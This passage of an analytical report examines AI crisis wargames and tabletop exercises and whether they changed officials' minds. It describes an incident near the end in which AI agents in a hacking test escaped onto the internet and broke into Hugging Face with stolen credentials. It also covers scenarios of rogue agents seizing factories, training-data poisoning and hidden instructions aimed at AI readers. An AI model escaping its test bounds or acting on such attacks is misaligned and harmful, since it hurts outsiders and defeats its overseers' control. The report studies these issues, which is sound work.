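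| Worries move from privacy and bias to catastrophe | Radically transformative AI is within reach of a single session | Probably little |

The designers say they built in the first of these, so their finding that companies outpaced governments in most games partly reflects their own rule. Players could have countered its effect by regulating early, so their failure to do so is of some interest, but the result is not a discovery about real companies.

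The rule about speed has the widest effects. The designers made AI advance faster than they thought most likely, partly because a game set in 2050 would need an invented political world, and partly so that the experience would lead players to conclude that progress "might be faster than they expected". Because the designers chose the pace, seeing AGI arrive within a few hours teaches players nothing about when it will arrive, just as a scripted disaster is no evidence of danger. In 2019 Avin and colleagues wrote that they stressed this bias towards fast progress in every debriefing. That is good practice, though players then have to discount the part of the day that the designers had made most vivid.

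Changing a rule and playing again would show which patterns depend on it. The study's games don't allow this comparison, because the core rules barely changed over the period it covers and it excludes games that used a major addition from 2023. Its 43 games therefore provide little more evidence than a single game would on any question that the rules largely decide.

Other observations are harder to blame on the rules. Players often refused to believe that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, although the game allowed it. Western players felt less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments. Even Americans had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. This last problem matters because who holds power in Washington is one of the biggest variables in the game, Gruetzemacher told Axios.

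### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that writes forecasts about advanced AI, runs a similar exercise based on its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its research fiftyfold. The company cannot tell whether the AI shares its goals, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

A notice for a session in Canada, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, explains the format. Play starts in January 2028, just after a leading American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee and writes code as well as the company's best engineers. The participants play:

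- the American government
- the AI company's leaders
- the company's safety team
- China
- the press and public
- the AI systems themselves

A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else and decides contested actions, rolling dice if the result is truly uncertain. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and represents one to three months. A session lasts three or four hours, so it covers at most eight turns, or two years. This exercise begins with highly capable AI, whereas Intelligence Rising builds up to it, often over more than a decade. Starting there leaves more time to explore the consequences, but players have to accept more assumptions at the outset.

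The AI systems have a player of their own, unlike the companies in Intelligence Rising. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, recounts playing this part in one session. He began by rolling dice, and his character became more capable every round. In at least some sessions, the AI player draws the systems' goals at random, and these may agree with what people want, conflict with it, or do some of both.

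Adler recognized that a real superintelligence would make better plans than he could. This is an extreme form of Levine's complaint about "ersatz people". An American official playing a Soviet leader could at least study Soviet leaders, but a person playing a superintelligence has no example to study and can easily underestimate what it could do, or give it human ambitions that it would not have.

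There seems to be no published count of how these sessions end. By one player's account, the endings depend heavily on the starting assumptions. In a session where the organisers made the American government unusually worried and competent, the human side won easily by pausing AI development. In another, where China had those qualities instead, the AIs won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that anyone told the result of a session should also ask what its starting assumptions were.

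Information on who has taken part is also thin. Wikipedia's *AI Futures Project* mentions people from universities, technology and public policy, without numbers.

*AI 2027* lists wargames among the things that informed it, so earlier games helped shape the scenario, which now shapes later games. If a session turns out much like the scenario, the similarity does not independently confirm either.

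### What players may notice, and what they have to assume

The organisers think that telling a story in detail exposes problems that an argument can hide. Their AI Futures Project paper, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, recommends asking what would happen next under any proposal. For example, many people want the United States to beat China to AGI. If it did so by a year, it could spend that year sabotaging Chinese laboratories, negotiating, or getting richer, but people who want to win the race often have not decided which.

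Their best example is a mistake they made while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and changed their real policy priorities too. They had a good reason to change their minds, and it holds whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047. But they were writing a scenario, not playing a game, so the example is stronger evidence for the value of thinking in detail than for the value of playing.

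They argue for the exercise on the grounds that each participant pursues the interests of one role, so the story is less likely to depend on somebody conveniently failing to act. This is a good argument, and close to Schelling's for separate teams. For example, a person playing China may break an agreement that a writer could have China keep because the plot needs it.

The opposing case is that the games attract people who already worry about AI and require them to assume what sceptics dispute. TIME's reporter wrote that the organisers' view, that very powerful AI is coming within a few years and is probably dangerous, is "baked into the game's rules". Players in some Intelligence Rising sessions read in the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, that the organisers had invited them for their "unique background" in developing or regulating AI. Such people bring useful knowledge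 but are not a representative sample of officials.

The organisers also want to persuade. The first purpose CSER lists is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in governments and companies. Gruetzemacher told TIME he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". He told Axios he would like members of the Trump administration to play, because it might help them see the need for some coordination on AI development.

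A vivid game might still bring an official closer to the truth if she dismisses fast AI progress only because it sounds like science fiction. But this works only if the organisers are right about the risk, and the game cannot show that they are. The AI Futures Project itself warns that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them, and that writing a detailed scenario can make the writers too confident in it.

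The games are best for exploring conditional questions, such as what governments would wish they had prepared if AI advanced as quickly as it does in the scenario. Players learn something useful when they find that nobody can verify an agreement.

### How the assumptions have held up

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that their deliberately fast timetable from 2020 proved a surprisingly good guide to AI progress up to 2024. AI has continued to advance quickly since then, so sceptics who thought the pace absurd in 2020 have less reason to think so in October 2026. However, the designers made the comparison themselves, and the levels of their technology tree are broad enough that they could have judged the match generously.

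They did less well on who would lead and what would hold the others back. The early game treated talented researchers as the scarce resource, but computing power has since become at least as important. It also put large, established companies in charge and brought in start-ups only as outside shocks, but start-ups produced many of the leading systems. The designers acknowledge both changes, and the newer choice of OpenAI or DeepSeek as a team partly corrects the game's treatment of start-ups.

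The specific dates look less reliable. In the Paris game, the United States and China were on the brink of war in 2026. That has not happened, though a single playthrough is not a forecast. The Montréal session seems to follow a later timeline than *AI 2027*, the scenario the exercise came from. It starts in January 2028 with AI that has only just matched the best engineers at coding, while in *AI 2027* AI is already speeding up research fiftyfold during 2027.

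The games can be roughly right about how fast AI advances but wrong about how dangerous it is. AI could advance as fast as the technology tree allows and still turn out to be easier or harder to control than the model in Paris.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the game can change players' beliefs a great deal. In their experience, it made people more willing to discuss the possibility of enormous change from AI, and more aware of how other people's plans could defeat their own. Players also tended to arrive fairly confident about how AI would progress and leave less sure. That last change would count as learning under Levy's definition, and it is more reassuring than alarm alone because it doesn't require any particular belief about when AGI will come.

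The facilitators acknowledge that these are their impressions from talking to players during and just after games. Players who have spent hours with an enthusiastic host are likely to be polite about the game. Adler also claims a change of mind in his title, but he had worked on AI safety before he played, so his case is weak evidence of how the exercise would affect a sceptic.

Better evidence may already exist. CSER says that the organisers survey participants before and after play and will publish the results "shortly". According to the 2025 study, a separate analysis of surveys and interviews will follow "in due course". No published results from either could be found by October 2026. Even those surveys could not show what playing added without a comparison group of people who read about the subject instead. No survey of participants in the AI 2027 exercise was found.

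In answer to their third question, the facilitators say that running the games gave them a more visceral feeling for the speed of AI progress, and that they now expect the world to be dramatically different in 10 or 20 years. But ChatGPT appeared and AI improved enormously over the same four years, and people who never played also became more impressed by AI, so it is impossible to tell how much the games contributed.

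Serving officials have mostly encountered such scenarios in other settings, such as the exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he started a series of scenario-planning meetings on AGI in the White House Situation Room in 2022. Officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, among others, tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, and played the two against each other to see how a race might go. Sullivan grew more worried about catastrophic AI while in office, but TIME does not report him crediting the meetings for this, and their details remain classified.

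## AI crisis exercises for serving officials, 2024 to 2026

Most AI crisis exercises for serving officials last a few hours, follow a script, and give players far less freedom than Intelligence Rising does. RAND has run many of these exercises, using a method it devised for nuclear weapons.

### The "Day After" method

In the 1990s RAND used exercises called "The Day After" to study the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries and how to counter it. It then applied the method to attacks on computer networks. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise in which senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries worked through such an attack during a regional military crisis. They proposed ways to make such a crisis less likely or less harmful. According to RAND's *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, they also wanted to avoid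 overreacting to what was still "largely a hypothetical problem".

AGI is hypothetical too, and experts do not even agree on its definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, argue that its effects could be so large, and are so hard to foresee, that the US government will probably make most of its policy in response to particular crises. They therefore want officials to think through some of those crises beforehand. A session takes two hours and requires no preparation:

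1. Between ten and 16 people play the Principals Committee, the president's most senior national security advisers. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.
3. They discuss what is happening, consider options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.
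4. The story moves on, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.
5. The facilitator asks them to reconsider their first recommendations. In some sessions they also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare several sessions and list the judgements players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted, and the prepared plans ("playbooks") they thought the government should have. The lists include needs that the discussion only implied, so they are partly the analysts' interpretation.

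This tabletop exercise has no live opponent, so it provides no evidence of how an adversary would behave. RAND's questions also influence the answers. Analysts look for capabilities that players wished they had, so a group that found the existing arrangements adequate, or the crisis far-fetched, would contribute little to the final report. A long list of needs is useful to a planner, but it doesn't show that the players became more worried.

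In October 2025, Rich Girven, one of the researchers, reported that RAND had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios in about a year, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 700 player places, or an average of 13 or 14 per session. Girven mentions policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, but does not say how many of the players were serving officials. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* later reported hundreds of simulations.

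### Robot Insurgency, from first news to recommendation

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Players first learn that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world but do not know who is responsible.

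All four groups spent much of the first turn on who or what was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had launched it, players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the president would need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had escaped human control, the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread.

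Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to switch off vulnerable machines, but did not know which were most at risk or whether the government could organise a shutdown on that scale. For a list of infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the broad sectors the Department of Homeland Security already uses.

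In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Every group wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also thought it would need other countries' help, including China's. Players in one session pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications networks they would use to ask for that help. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players thought citizens might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

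Smith and colleagues drew three main priorities from these discussions. The government needed to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, probably with help from AI companies. It needed backups and secure communications for critical infrastructure. It also needed a plan, written before the crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down infected machines. The players also wanted a back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI, much as Iklé, after Ivy League, had wanted better preparation for using the hotline.

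The most useful of these lessons is to establish who is responsible for an attack before retaliating. A player who had urged the president to confront China would discover in the second turn that China was innocent. The lesson holds even if attacks by rogue AI agents are very unlikely. The exercise is no evidence that such attacks are likely, because the organisers had scripted the culprits, partly to explore a loss of control.

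It is also unclear how much the findings reveal about officials. The groups varied greatly:

| Participants | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants, 11 of them in the fourth session, had worked in government, and the figures do not separate serving officials from former ones. RAND had chosen the analysts for their knowledge of AI and AI policy. So where all four groups asked for the same thing, one group of officials was agreeing with three groups made up mostly of people who already studied the subject.

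Smith and colleagues don't describe a questionnaire before or after play. The closest equivalent is at the end, when the facilitator asks players whether they would now change their first recommendation. But by then players have learned who committed the fictional attack, so they could say yes without thinking any differently about the real world.

RAND planned to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving players a fast way to attribute the attack. The first series shows only that players asked for this capability, so the new run would be an improvement because it could show whether having it helped them decide.

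### Three other scenarios

RAND has published findings from several other scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers a race between the United States and China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers games held between June 2025 and April 2026, whose players included former federal officials, academics and law students. Girven also named the Cyber Surprise scenario as the subject of a future report.

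| Scenario | Sessions | What happens | What players wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. | The ability to check such claims, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. | Above all, better biological surveillance and early warning |
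| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI's safety and its effect on jobs. Physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. | Faster attribution, and better coordination with allies and state governments |

Two Moonshots provides the best evidence on whether these sessions change minds, and most of it suggests that they do not. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Players who worried most about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Everyone had heard the same briefing, and few people decide in two hours whether they fear China or AI more, so the players probably brought these priorities with them. But RAND has no earlier answers to compare, so it cannot rule out that some players formed their view during the session.

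In Viral Uplift, players disagreed about whether AI transforms biological threats or only worsens existing ones, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The demand for early warning did not depend on resolving either disagreement. A government could have seen the need for it from COVID-19, which had already killed millions of people and did not involve AI.

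The claim from Societal Warfare is harder to accept. RAND says players "found" that hostile propaganda succeeded because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. That may well be true, but none of the players was a target of the propaganda. They could judge that this explanation fit the scenario, but playing the game could not show them why real Americans would believe a message.

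### Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

The European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe seem to have come much closer to involving the right people. RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. They held one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers.

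The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a company that the players' government had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the company, ministers would have to admit a failure of oversight and damage a business they had promoted. They also had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

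In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. The ministers could no longer control the problem by pressuring one company.

Officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They could not decide which systems to protect first, because nobody had assessed how exposed each one was. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries. The findings are useful because they reflect what officials failed to do as well as what they said they wanted.

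The remedies are less certain. One priority was to agree in advance on the thresholds at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. But unless somebody can measure when a government has crossed a threshold, officials might argue about which stage they had reached, as in Schelling's allied game. The FlowGPT ministers lacked that sort of information.

Another priority was independent technical capacity to evaluate AI. One of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, exists to provide this for Britain, and the scenario was designed so that players would suffer from not having it. The exercise was therefore very unlikely to lead officials to the opposite view, and some may already have believed that such capacity was needed. The conclusion may still be correct, since a government that relies on a company to report the dangers of its own product has an obvious problem.

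RAND's published summary, dated 1 July 2026, reports priorities and gives no measure of what the officials believed before and after.

Simon Grimm wrote in *Getting frontier access* that Germany's National Security Council had just announced an AI Security Institute. Neither Grimm nor CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* connects that decision to the German session or any other exercise. Germany already had an example to copy in Britain's institute, and CEPA lists France among the countries that launched an international network of such institutes in 2024.

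### Exercises that governments ran themselves

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts from agencies and companies met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia. They practised sharing information and working together during an attack on a system that used AI.

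CISA held the exercise to help it write a playbook for such incidents, which it expected to publish by the end of the year. SecurityWeek reported that a second exercise would test the playbook with companies that already used AI in critical infrastructure. CISA had therefore already decided to write a playbook when it held the first exercise. The participants may have improved the playbook, and learning a procedure counts as learning on Levy's definition, but nothing suggests that CISA needed the exercise to convince it that AI incidents mattered.

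Two exercises in early 2025 also dealt with preparation. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran one at the Paris AI summit on 11 February to strengthen cooperation in a crisis. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), a briefing for the people running the exercise, describes attackers who establish a hidden presence and later strike a fictional national airport. One of their methods is to poison an AI system's training data, which plants a flaw they can trigger later. That spring, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day of AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, participants came from government, universities and business. The Privy Council Office's role as co-host shows that people near the top of the Canadian government took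 the subject seriously before the exercise.

One NATO exercise mainly concerned coordination. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes how JATEC, a joint NATO and Ukrainian training centre in Poland, simulated simultaneous attacks on computer systems, physical targets and public information (FDD, 2026). The NATO teams did not coordinate as well as a real crisis would require, and one observer complained that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other". Participants could see this problem for themselves, and knowing about it would be useful whether or not an attack involved AI.

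The clearest link between an exercise and a decision comes from the US Army. In September 2025, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll brought together about 15 chief executives for an AI tabletop exercise. That exercise launched Project ARIA, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an article by the Army's own press office on EIN Presswire. The project would supply AI tools to units in the field, automate parts of the budget process, and use AI to manage supplies.

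A second exercise followed at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, with 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The Army asked participants which existing AI tools would help, and said it would try promising ones within 30 to 90 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, took away 19 points to consider, none of which was a particular product.

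The Army is unusual in naming an exercise as the start of a programme. But it designed the second exercise to speed up its use of AI, and several of the participating companies sell AI or cybersecurity products, so they were unlikely to advise against buying them. Driscoll may also have used the first exercise to launch something he already wanted. The case shows that an exercise can lead quickly to action when the sponsor controls the money and agrees with the conclusions, but it provides no evidence that anyone became more aware of AI's dangers.

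### Congress against an AI playing China

On 21 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives committees on homeland security and China played a wargame at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that congressional staff also took part. The members played the American government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played China.

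The game described in CSIS's *Red Kraken* was set in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and American intelligence detecting preparations for cyberattacks on transport. Each side divided a limited supply of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were conventional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer risks, such as false sensor data and malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI reads. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

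The members spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. In the second move, the members protected the main transport centres, and Red Kraken added attacks on the commercial software and services that connect shippers, terminals and the military. In the third move, Red Kraken attacked AI systems that schedule and route cargo, so that American planners would work from corrupted information.

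CSIS concludes that every defensive choice revealed the members' priorities and let the attacker look for weaker targets. Much of that follows from the rules if Red Kraken could see the defences before it attacked, as CSIS's description suggests. Suppose each side has 20 tokens, an invented number. If the members put two on each of the ten targets, Red Kraken can put five on each of four targets and win those four. If the members put four on each of five targets and leave the rest undefended, Red Kraken can win the other five with three tokens each. With equal budgets of this size, an attacker who moves second can always find a target it can win.

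Regardless of the scoring, members could still learn that moving American troops to a war in the Pacific depends on commercial ports and software, and that a delay of a few days could matter. A politician who had pictured a cyberattack mainly as a power cut might not have considered this.

Americans usually play America's enemies in wargames, and Red Kraken was an attempt to solve this old problem. CSIS trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. But the material also included CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy, and it covered only operations that had been detected. The game showed only that the AI agent could exploit weak defences. CSIS says it demonstrated how well an AI agent can imitate Beijing, but nobody could compare the agent's moves with what China would have done.

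CSIS's first recommendation to Congress was to encourage more games with AI agents, a type of game CSIS itself designs. It also recommended renewing a law on sharing information about cyberattacks and passing two bills on cybersecurity funding. At least one of these bills was already before Congress in June, so it did not come from the July game. The game gave members another argument for the bill, which is a legitimate use of a game.

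CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) announced that only the opening would be public, so outsiders must rely largely on what Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members, said before and after the exercise. Before reporters left the room, he told the players that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI. In a statement afterwards, republished by EIN Presswire, he said China was "no longer months behind us".

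This is much more likely to be loose wording than a real change of belief within a single week. The game could not have justified such a change anyway, because a fictional crisis in 2027 contains no information about how good Chinese AI was in 2026. McCaul also said he was unsure whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of AI agents in games of this kind, and that Taiwan was badly prepared for cyberattacks. The first point may have been new to him, but it closely matches advice that CSIS, the organiser, had already given.

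McCaul called the wargame "an important exercise" for the committees and mentioned the "extensive briefings" from companies that had come before it.

### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

The most important of those briefings concerned Mythos, an AI model that can find weaknesses in software on its own. Anthropic unveiled it in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could do harm in the wrong hands. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) reports that the company briefed the House Homeland Security Committee on the model in May, two months before the wargame. The committee later said that members had watched Mythos find vulnerabilities, and that the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to such tools. According to its advance notice, the July game would explore what would happen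 if China obtained a model as capable as Mythos.

Mint's *How Anthropic’s mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that in April Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Mythos could threaten small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. People familiar with the matter said a White House briefing had contributed to his alarm. The administration had previously emphasised beating China and removing obstacles to AI. It now asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos and considered formal oversight of the most advanced models.

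In June President Trump signed an executive order on AI's cyber capabilities. It told three departments to develop a classified process for measuring those capabilities and to design a voluntary framework, according to the subcommittee chairman's description in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

This took about two months, whereas Nixon took five years to sign his directive after hearing the nuclear war plan. A voluntary framework is much easier to order than a new war plan, but officials also did not have to accept a scenario before Mythos could worry them, because the model existed and its makers could show what it did. However, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, thought Mythos was not the existential threat people were treating it as, as long as everyone used such tools to strengthen their defences.

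In July a real incident came much closer to RAND's scenarios. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CSIS, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to achieve the test's goal. OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. For a few days the public knew about the attack but not who was responsible, which was roughly the position of the players in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, though with far less at stake.

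The break-in is better evidence than any scripted exercise that AI agents can escape a test and attack outsiders, because its outcome was not decided in advance. But the agents did not take over factories or kill anyone, so an official who already doubted the more extreme scenarios could reasonably still doubt them.

The break-in also makes it much harder to tell what the exercises achieved. OpenAI reached its conclusion about the break-in the day before the House members played. CSIS's account opens with the incident and presents the game as a response to events of this kind, although its staff must have started building Red Kraken well before. If a member of either committee became more worried about AI that week, the game, the break-in, the Mythos demonstration and the ordinary news could all have contributed. The European officials finished playing before July, so their recommendations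 do not reflect the break-in. But if any of them now take rogue AI more seriously than they did in the spring, the break-in could easily be the reason, rather than FlowGPT.

Officials have said little to suggest that the exercises changed their minds. McCaul valued the House game but did not say that it had changed his view of AI's dangers. The Army says an exercise led it to start a programme to use more AI. Vance's alarm followed a briefing about a real model rather than an exercise.

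By October 2026, the White House was still refusing to impose regulations and preferred to let AI companies promise to police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The same article cites an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately rehearsing what they would do after an AI disaster, including how they would educate Congress.
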